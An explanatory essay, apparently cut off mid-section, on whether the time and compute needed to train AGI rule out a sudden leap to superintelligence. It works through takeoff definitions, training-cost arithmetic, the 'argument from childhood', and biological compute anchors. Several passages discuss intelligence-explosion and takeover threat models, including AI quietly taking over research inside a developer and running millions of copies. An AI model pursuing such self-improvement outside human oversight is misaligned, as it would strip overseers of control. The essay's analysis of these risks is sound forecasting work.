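# The time and money needed to train a machine to general intelligence, and whether they rule out a sudden leap to superintelligence

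## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. Part of the argument concerns the resources needed for training, which gives today's AI systems their abilities. In training, computers adjust a system's internal numbers using very large amounts of data, which takes time, chips, electricity and money. Some people infer that superintelligence cannot arrive suddenly, because a learning system would need years of training and enormous, continued spending before it became generally capable. Others blame inefficient methods for today's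 training time and expense, and think the right algorithm would learn in weeks on cheap hardware.

A "sudden" transition here means one from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or less. The time and money needed to reach human level delay the start of this transition but need not slow it. People could spend twenty years and a trillion dollars building a machine that then improves itself to superintelligence in eight weeks. The sceptical argument therefore works only if the steps after human level also take a lot of time or money.

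### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

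Good also expected the price to be "exceedingly high". He estimated that simulating a whole man might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million. He expected the machine to learn from an instructor through reward and punishment, much as a child does. The paper that introduced the intelligence explosion therefore already contains most of the points a sceptic would raise. Good's answer was a guess that, if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. He did not derive the doubling or give a timetable for the explosion. He thought the machine would more likely than not exist before the year 2000, but none was built by then.

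Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the short timetable explicit in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He reasoned by analogy that natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while people run the trials in their heads, thousands of times faster, and a machine could widen that gap again. He wrote of a new era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such machine. Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts, so that success would come only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If he was right, the first human-level machine would have more computing power than it needed.

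Vinge called the event the Singularity, and people have since used the word in different senses. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it in the mathematical sense, for a curve that climbs towards infinity before some fixed date, though Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to do so. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses it more loosely, for the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. No estimate of training costs could do much to refute a claim that weak. A sudden transition requires more than a little acceleration, but not infinite growth.

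The debate's terms for speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described a scenario in which a machine rewrites itself in ever faster cycles and reaches superintelligence within "weeks, hours". His later book of the same name calls the passage from human level to superintelligence a takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff in the book lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use two speeds instead, and their fast takeoff of months, weeks or days is close to the sudden transition defined above. They would call a three-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate, so two people who seem to disagree about whether a fast takeoff is possible may be using the term differently.

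### Experience, computation, calendar time and money

A claim that a machine would need "years of training" may refer to experience, computation or wall-clock time. Forecasters measure experience as subjective time, which is how long a human would need to live through what the learner has been through. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A count of FLOP is a total amount of work, while FLOP/s is a speed. Wall-clock time is the calendar time that training takes. The money needed for training is a separate quantity.

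Suppose a learner needs a thousand days of experience, about 2.7 years. One copy on one machine would take a thousand days to gather it. A thousand copies on a thousand machines, pooling what they learn, would gather the same amount in one day. Both cases use a thousand machine-days, so the computation is the same and the rent is roughly the same. A buyer, though, would have to pay for a thousand machines instead of one.

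The thousand copies have each lived only one day, so they can't learn from consequences that take a month to show up, as they might in managing a research project. Adding more one-day copies wouldn't help. Forecasters use the term "effective horizon length" for the subjective time a learner must spend, on average, to get one useful piece of feedback. Long horizons raise the total experience required. They also set a minimum calendar time for training, unless the learner can practise in a simulation that runs faster than the world does.

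A learner's sample efficiency is how little data or experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. People are the usual standard of comparison, and the lifetime anchor applies that comparison literally by estimating training compute from the computation that a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The result is a number of FLOP, which doesn't imply how many years a machine would take to perform them. Childhood is also a poor guide to calendar time because, as Bostrom pointed out, each new copy of an artificial mind can start with all the knowledge that its predecessors accumulated, instead of learning from birth as every human must.

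### How a present-day model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is one continuous process that adjusts those parameters using data or feedback. The first stage, pretraining, uses text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. The program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. This process is repeated over trillions of tokens. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on the methods behind openly released models, gives 15.5 trillion for one of them.

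In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts problems, a check scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to success more likely next time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer quickly. The paper notes that progress in biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Running a thousand copies of a model does not help much if every copy needs results from cells that are still growing.

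Running the finished model takes much less computation than training it, because the parameters stay fixed and the computer only calculates outputs. The developer can copy the trained parameters onto as many machines as it owns, so it pays for training once and then pays for each use.

Training compute is the total FLOP that a training run uses, and a simple rule approximates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

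*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much, because each layer needs one calculation of that size for its parameters and another for the signal it passes back to the previous layer. That adds four FLOP, for a total of six. If the program goes through the data more than once, the tokens are counted again each time.

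By this rule, training an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. How long that takes depends on the hardware. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips in large training runs spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation at 30–50% of peak. At 40%, the cluster delivers 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and finishes in 1.5 million seconds, a little over 17 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $8 million. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 57,000 years to get through the same text. These figures all describe the same training run. Doubling the number of chips would halve the 17 days and leave the other figures unchanged, at least until the chips began to slow one another down.

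The rule is rough. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. The rule also misses some of the computation in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. The larger problem is that developers often do not publish the inputs. Epoch AI considers its best-documented estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its speculative ones to within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

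A raw FLOP count also leaves out algorithmic progress, which is improvement in method that gives the same capability for less training compute. Effective compute accounts for this progress by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, the imaginary run above counts as 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, although its actual FLOP count and electricity bill are unchanged.

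### Three bills

The $8 million in the example pays for a single successful run. Epoch AI likewise defines training compute as only the operations needed to train the final version of a system. This definition makes models comparable, but it leaves out most of what a developer has to pay for.

Developers also spend money on the research that leads up to the final run. This covers salaries, failed runs, the many small experiments that show which ideas deserve a large one, and now computing time for AI systems that do some of this work. Outsiders know little about how much is spent. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from developers, and they say the data needed includes how research spending is split between people, experiments and AI labour.

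Buying ten thousand chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $300 million, not including the buildings to house them, while renting them for 17 days would cost $8 million. Charging the whole investment to one model would overstate its cost, because the same chips go on to train other models and serve customers. But the investment can't be ignored if nobody will rent out a cluster of the necessary size.

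The relevant cost depends on who is training the model. A group that uses a known method on rented chips pays for little beyond the training run. A group that has to discover the method also pays for the research, and one that needs more chips than the market can supply has to pay to build new capacity. People who call AGI cheap and people who call it ruinously expensive may be counting different costs for the same model.

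### Where cost enters the loop

*Superintelligence 6* reproduces the formula from Bostrom's book for the speed of a takeoff: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An explosion requires the effort to outpace the resistance. The time and money needed for training count mostly as recalcitrance, and they could slow a takeoff in several ways.

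The simplest constraint is delay. Ord uses "generation time" for the length of one cycle of the feedback loop in which an AI helps to build its successor. If the generation time stays at three months, there are four generations a year, however capable each one is. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before (three months, then six weeks, then three weeks), infinitely many fit within six months. Ord shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. This constrains a singularity in his sense more than it constrains a sudden transition, which could happen in one or two very large jumps. Chan and colleagues say that current training runs take up to three months or more, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much such slow steps would hold back progress.

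A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps speeding up because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Such an explosion would avoid the cost of that construction, but it would still need computing time for experiments and for any retraining the improvements require.

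An expensive AGI removes one route to a sudden transition and strengthens another. Bostrom suggested that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. A participant in the reading group replied that this would be surprising, because if hardware were cheap and useful, the project would already be using a lot of it. The reply seems right for a project that already uses one of the largest clusters in the world, since there is no cluster a thousand times larger to buy. It is much weaker if a small group with little hardware finds the right algorithm. However, a developer with an enormous training cluster can use it to run copies of the AGI on the day training ends. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, if they cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's existing compute could sustain the equivalent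 of at least millions of top human researchers.

Cost also affects how many groups could attempt this and whether they could do it in secret. Many organisations can afford $8 million, but far fewer can finance their own data centres, and those who do leave traces in chip orders and power connections. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, need about 14 megawatts by Epoch AI's formula for power draw. Outsiders who see a data centre can learn its capacity, but not how it is being used. Developers use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of the research in such a company without anyone outside knowing.

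## Would a machine have to be raised for decades, like a child?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to write a program that could pass for a human in typed conversation. He expected the obstacle to be programming, not hardware. The electronic parts of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he would have been surprised if the machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. Working every day of the year, they would write about 1.1 billion digits, which fits his storage estimate. He thought a quicker method would be desirable.

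Turing's quicker method was to program a child's mind and educate it. He treated an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that something like it would be fairly easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating this "child machine" would take as much work as educating a human child.

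One childhood would take far less labour than the 3,000 years of programmers' work, but Turing expected to need more than one. The first child machine would probably learn badly. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it did, change the design and start again. Turing hoped this would go faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a cure. But if every design needed a twenty-year upbringing before anyone could judge it, ten designs tried one after another would take two hundred years, four times as long as the sixty programmers would need. His method saves time only if a short course of lessons shows whether a design is any good, or if people teach many designs at once.

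Turing also saw that teaching by reward and punishment alone would be slow, because the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to guess the words of a poem, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore wanted a second channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. Modern training has a similar division. Pretraining corrects a language model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt may earn only a single score.

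### The argument from childhood

Turing thought of education as a way to save time, but the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used the same comparison with children to argue that superintelligence could not arrive quickly. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Cegłowski (2016) listed the premises he thought Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion needed, including that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics. He pointed out that, besides having fast chips, the mind would have to redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything on a human timescale.

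His "argument from childhood" gives reasons to doubt that it could. Even the cleverest person starts life helpless and needs years to get a grip on the world. Cegłowski allowed that an AI might develop faster, but he thought it unclear how much faster, for these reasons:

- **World speed.** Learning about the real world means observing it, and events in the world take seconds or longer.
- **Human company.** The first AI will have only humans to interact with, so it will have to develop at a human pace.
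- **Long childhoods.** More intelligent animals take longer to grow up, so people might have to babysit an AI for decades before it became dangerous.

Ted Chiang's 2010 science-fiction novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* follows people who raise "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn roughly as children do. Raising the first generation takes so long that the platform they run on becomes obsolete, and a trainer called Ana asks a robotics company to pay for moving them to a new one. The company wants superhuman AI, and one of its staff is disappointed that a digient who writes code does it like any other novice. He asks how many generations Ana would need to raise before she got a Turing. Ana fails to persuade the company, partly because it wants products and she is offering something closer to employees. She remains convinced that a machine would need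 twenty years to acquire the common sense a person gets from twenty years in the world, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

Ana has a creature to save, and her opinion need not be Chiang's, but he made a similar argument himself in an interview with Boing Boing (2010). He complained that most stories about AI assume two miracles, first creating software as smart as a human brain and then turning it into something as useful as a butler. When HAL 9000 first wakes in Arthur C. Clarke's *2010*, it announces that it is ready for its first lesson, which no newborn could say. Chiang asked where HAL had learned English, or learned what it means to be ready for a lesson.

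Chiang gave no figure in that interview, but said that it takes years to turn a human into a useful employee, and longer to produce a more useful one. When James Yeh mentioned the twenty years in *An Interview with Ted Chiang* (2019), Chiang neither defended nor revised the number. He said that the time it takes to raise anyone is a poor fit for the lifespan of software, since Apple had released ten versions of the iPhone during his cat's life.

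Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist first known for designing handheld computers, has a related objection. According to a set of reading notes on his book *A Thousand Brains*, he rejects a very fast takeoff because a machine built to learn a model of the world would still need time to learn it. The machine may have to watch natural processes unfold, or wait for someone to build an experiment or an observatory. This objection is about how people find things out, so it would apply to an artificial adult as much as to an artificial infant.

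### Does a machine have to learn at the speed of the world?

A learner doesn't have to watch events at the speed they happen if someone has recorded them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this the central point of its 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI's example is an old doctor who has seen twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years. That makes 100,000 visits, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical practice.

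The arithmetic is right, but a medical record contains only what the doctor chose to write down and the outcome of the treatment the patient actually had. Learning what a different treatment would have done usually requires a trial. One year of records also contains no outcome that takes five years to appear, so the 50,000 years are equivalent to a very large number of short careers. Older records would solve that problem, since the machine could read about a treatment and, within the same second, how the patient was doing decades later. So records remove most of the waiting for anything that has already happened and been written down.

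MIRI's other example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. MIRI guessed that AlphaGo had played about as many training games as Lee, although it was about two years old and he was 33. The guess was far too low. DeepMind's paper *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) reports that one stage of training used positions from 30 million separate games that the program had played against itself. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. AlphaGo therefore doesn't show that a machine can learn from as little practice as a person, but it is even stronger evidence than MIRI supposed that the amount of practice only weakly determines how many years training takes.

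AlphaGo could practise so fast because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, at any speed, but nobody has such rules for running a hospital ward. Chiang told Boing Boing that a virtual body in a virtual environment should work as well as a physical one if the simulation was detailed enough, but that the video games of the time were not nearly detailed enough. In the novella, Ana tells the company that a large enough society of digients could one day run at "hothouse speeds" without human help, though she privately doubts that it would produce a Turing. Her doubt seems reasonable, because a machine can learn from a simulation only what the simulation's makers knew how to put into it, or what follows from that by calculation. In Go this includes everything about the game, but a simulated society might become good only at living in the simulation.

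Ana's phrase about incompressible experience doesn't support the twenty years either. In information theory, a sequence is incompressible if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. A computer can still read such a sequence as fast as its hardware allows. Perhaps Ana means something stronger, that nobody can get the result of a life without going through all its steps in order. Even then, a faster machine would take each step in less time. Learning has to take years only if the learner must wait for something outside itself, which is Cegłowski's point about the speed of the world and doesn't depend on compression.

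I would be odd to claim, in any case, that a human life contains no redundancy.

 People sleep through about a third of it, and repeat much of the rest.

Hawkins's argument is stronger for new knowledge. If nobody has yet observed how a material behaves after ten years under load, a machine can't learn it by reading, unless theory is good enough to predict the answer. But a machine doesn't need unknown facts to match human experts, who don't know them either. Hawkins's argument therefore matters little for how long a machine takes to reach human level, and more for how quickly it can then go beyond what people know.

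### Human company and long childhoods

Cegłowski expected the first AI to learn from people in conversation, one exchange at a time. Language models learned first from what people had already written, including a great deal of conversation, without a teacher present. Turing had anticipated part of this when he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can succeed without the usual senses as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

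If a machine does need live human company, many people can talk to it at once. A person who is awake sixteen hours a day is awake for about 117,000 hours in twenty years. If a million people each talk to a copy of a system for half an hour, the copies accumulate more than four times that many hours in a single day. Combining what copies learn is routine during training. Every copy starts with the same parameters, processes a different part of the data, and calculates how its parameters should change. The computers then average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each benefits from the data the others processed.

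The million conversations can't provide a twenty-year friendship, so Cegłowski's premise holds for any skill that takes years of feedback to learn. It doesn't hold for machine development in general, and he weakened it himself by including "other baby superintelligences" in the company an AI would keep, since they could talk to one another as fast as their hardware allowed.

The comparison with animals is the weakest of his reasons. A young animal has to grow a body and a brain while it learns, so a long childhood may reflect slow growth as much as slow learning. A computer's hardware is full-sized from the start. Language models even show the opposite trend in one respect, since Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger models reached a given level of performance after fewer tokens than smaller ones. The larger models needed more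 computation per token, but a developer can supply that by using more chips rather than training for longer.

Chiang would not accept language models as a counterexample, because he doubts that they know anything. In January 2025, in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), he compared a language model to someone trying to rephrase an answer they have read but not really understood. He blamed the architecture, and thought that more data and processing power would not make the models capable of actual reasoning. If he is right, a longer upbringing wouldn't help such a model, so his objection differs from Ana's. Progress since then has weakened it where answers are easy to check. The gains in mathematics and coding that Chan and colleagues describe came largely from further training of language models, in a field where Chiang's fictional digient was still a novice after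 years of care.

He also told Crockett that parents teach morality by asking children to imagine being in someone else's place, and that nobody knows how to build a machine that can imagine this. Months of training may have produced fluent and skilful systems that still lack this ability. That would be a serious gap in a machine that people had to trust, but it wouldn't obviously stop the machine from doing AI research.

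### What an upbringing costs, and how copying spreads the cost

If Ana was right and an artificial mind needed twenty years of experience, raising it would be slow but cheap by the standards of machine learning. If it learns while it runs, as people do, and a child's thinking takes as much computation as an adult's, its whole upbringing would take twenty times as much computation as one year of its adult work. A full-time teacher, at an assumed $100,000 a year, would add $2 million over the twenty years, a quarter of the rent for the imaginary training run in the previous section.

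Current methods produce a very different ratio. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10³⁰ FLOP and one copy ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, running that copy for a year would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

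Those inputs are a forecast about a system that did not exist, and the ratio for an ordinary language model can be far lower. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and running takes about two, so the number of parameters cancels out:

training cost ÷ cost of one year's running ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens processed in that year

The imaginary model in the previous section trained on 10 trillion tokens. A copy that processes ten tokens a second gets through about 315 million in a year, which makes the ratio about 95,000. Ten tokens a second is an arbitrary speed, and a faster copy would lower the ratio. But the ratio is still thousands of times higher than the one for a childhood, mainly because the model trains on far more language than any child hears.

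Copying the machine spreads either cost over all the copies. If *R* is the ratio of that cost to the cost of running one copy for a year, and *N* copies each work for one year, then each year of work costs 1 + *R*/*N* times the running cost alone. The table shows the results for rounded values of *R*.

| Copies working for one year | Twenty-year upbringing (*R* = 20) | Imaginary language model (*R* = 100,000) | Karnofsky's human-level AI (*R* = 300 million) |
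|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 100,001 | 300,000,001 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 101 | 300,001 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 1.1 | 301 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

With a ratio of 20, a thousand copies are enough to make the cost of raising the machine negligible. With Karnofsky's ratio, training remains most of the total cost until the developer runs hundreds of millions of copies, or fewer copies for many years.

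The same ratios determine how many AI workers the training hardware could run as soon as training ends. A computer that has raised one mind in real time for twenty years can run one adult mind. A cluster that has trained Karnofsky's human-level AI in three months can run more than a billion copies at once, because in those months it did as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years. Raising one mind in real time therefore takes far less computing but gives a less explosive start, unless the developer can quickly rent much more hardware than it used for training. That might not be difficult, since one mind would use so little.

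From the beginning, Chiang conceded the main point about copying. Ana knows that anyone could take a snapshot of a digient and duplicate it without limit, and Chiang told Boing Boing that once one AI was trained, it might be possible to copy it. But he insisted that somebody still had to train the first one, which affects when human-level AI arrives. Cegłowski's remark about redesign is a stronger argument against a sudden transition. Copying preserves an upbringing only while the design stays the same, and a mind that had to grow up again after each improvement would improve very slowly.

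### Learning on the job

When people apply this argument to language models, they talk about learning on the job rather than childhood. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that human employees are valuable less for their raw intellect than for their ability to build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work. He said the language models he had used could not do this. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions, which would never teach anyone to play.

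The missing ability is continual learning, which means acquiring new skills and knowledge over time without losing old ones. A developer can give a model a kind of memory by storing notes and adding them to the text it processes, but this does not change the model's parameters. Changing them risks catastrophic forgetting. Many skills depend on the same parameters, so adjustments that improve the model's performance on this week's work can damage something it learned long before. Ordinary training avoids much of this by mixing all kinds of material, which is hard when experience arrives one day at a time.

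*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) measured how much a model forgets when it is trained on new facts. When the researchers adjusted all the model's parameters in the usual way, its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. They also trained a model with a special memory layer, changing only the parts of that layer that the new facts used much more than earlier material did. This model learned the new facts equally well, but its score fell by only 11%. The result suggests that forgetting depends heavily on the training method and is not an unavoidable effect of learning. However, isolated facts are an easy case compared with the judgement that an employee develops over a year of projects.

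Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered a new version of the upbringing idea on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He described a superintelligence as something like a brilliant and very eager fifteen-year-old who knows little as yet but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, a developer releases a fast learner rather than a finished expert, and the learner then goes through a period of trial and error in each occupation.

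How much time this would add depends on whether the learning has to happen in sequence. If there are a thousand occupations and the first copy in each needs a year to become competent, all the copies can start on the same day and finish in one year. The developer can then copy any of the thousand specialists. Combining their skills in one model could be harder. MIRI assumed in 2017 that when one copy learned a new skill, the others could quickly have it too. This is true of identical copies whose changes a training program averages at every step. It is much less certain for copies that have spent a year learning different jobs separately, because merging their parameters could cause the same interference as catastrophic forgetting. The developer might have to record what all the copies did and train a new model on the records.

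Patel guessed that AI would not learn on the job as easily as people do until about 2032. But he also argued that a system with this ability, working throughout the economy and pooling what its copies learned, might in effect become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without further progress in algorithms. The lack of continual learning may therefore hold capabilities back for years and then make the transition to superintelligence more abrupt, which should worry anyone who relies on slow learning as a safeguard.

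David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect learning from experience to become the main source of progress. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predicted agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own actions and the consequences. To show what experience can add, they cite AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written, and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Because that program runs at computer speed, AlphaProof could learn from experience without being limited to human speed.

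Silver and Sutton also recognised that progress that depends on physical experience has to wait for actions to take effect. They gave the example of a new drug, which still needs trials in patients however quickly an AI designs it. They thought this might act as a natural brake on AI's improvement of itself. Only this part of Cegłowski's argument still holds now that developers train language models in months. An AI can learn what people have written down without a human childhood, but it still has to wait for consequences that nobody has recorded and no computer can simulate. How much this slows AI research depends on the experiments. A test of a small model can finish within hours, and a developer with more chips can run many such tests side by side, but a test of whether an idea works at full scale may take as long as a full training run.

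## How much computation does a human upbringing amount to?

Machines don't need decades of calendar time because children do, but a childhood can still serve as a measure of total work. The lifetime anchor uses that work as an estimate of training compute, and it has only two inputs:

lifetime anchor = the brain's speed in FLOP/s × the seconds from birth to adulthood

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. The brain's speed is much harder to estimate, because a brain doesn't add and multiply stored numbers as a computer does.

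### Counting spikes

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for his Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He looked for a computing speed that would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and did not try to find the minimum. He compared the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer.

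His main method follows the signals between nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels to thousands of junctions, called synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasoned that events inside a cell matter to the brain's performance only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out most of the chemistry. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which leads to this calculation:

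10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed about 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain couldn't supply the energy for long. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but they may miss the many neurons that rarely fire.

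The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from treating a synapse as a single addition. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can model this by adding one number to another. The high figure allows for complications. In a summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith also set aside 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's "decision" about whether to fire. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He was less sure about learning, which changes the synapses themselves, but thought it would probably fit within the range too, partly because those changes are slower than the signals.

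Some of these choices could change the estimate greatly. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Scaling up one group's artificial network for imitating a single neuron to a whole brain might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimate could also be lower, because many neurons may be redundant or noisy, and because evolution had to build the brain from living cells, on a small energy budget and without starting again from scratch. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

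He also tried to check the range in other ways. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling up from the retina to the brain multiplies this by 10³ to 10⁶, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and scaling up from recent neural-network models of it gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. A looser check comes from physics, since an ideal computer doing ordinary arithmetic on the brain's 20 watts could reach about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

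Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. With his central figure, the calculation is short:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

His main range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether an upbringing lasts twenty years or thirty hardly matters compared with that spread. The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, at a rental cost of about $1.4 million.

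### Why Cotra multiplied it by a thousand

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used this number to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. This definition is based on economic impact, so it doesn't match AGI exactly. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

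Cotra did not expect a machine to learn as efficiently as a child, so she multiplied the lifetime anchor by about 1,000, which gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. She admitted that the size of the factor was somewhat arbitrary, but she had several reasons for a large one. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was still far from transformative. Inefficiency also tends to compound, because a model ten times as large does ten times the computation for each second of experience and needs more experience too. She expected such a model to take about a hundred times the training compute. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a machine would have to acquire.

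Cotra's remaining reason was an analogy with other technology. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought training a mind was more like making something than running it.

Cotra then ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP, for around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Cotra argued that if that much computation had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. She therefore gave no probability to totals below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP.

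Even so, she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She objected that it implied companies were overlooking an enormous bargain, and that one affordable training run could take world economic growth directly from about 3% a year to about 30%. She expected technology to advance more continuously than that. Her expectation is reasonable, but her high estimates partly rest on it, so they are a poor argument against a sudden transition.

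### What evolution would add to the cost

A newborn's brain is the result of a long evolutionary search, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation that search took. Cotra's evolution anchor includes it by counting the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons.

Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Since most animals are tiny, Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor. She assumed that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any moment, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s:

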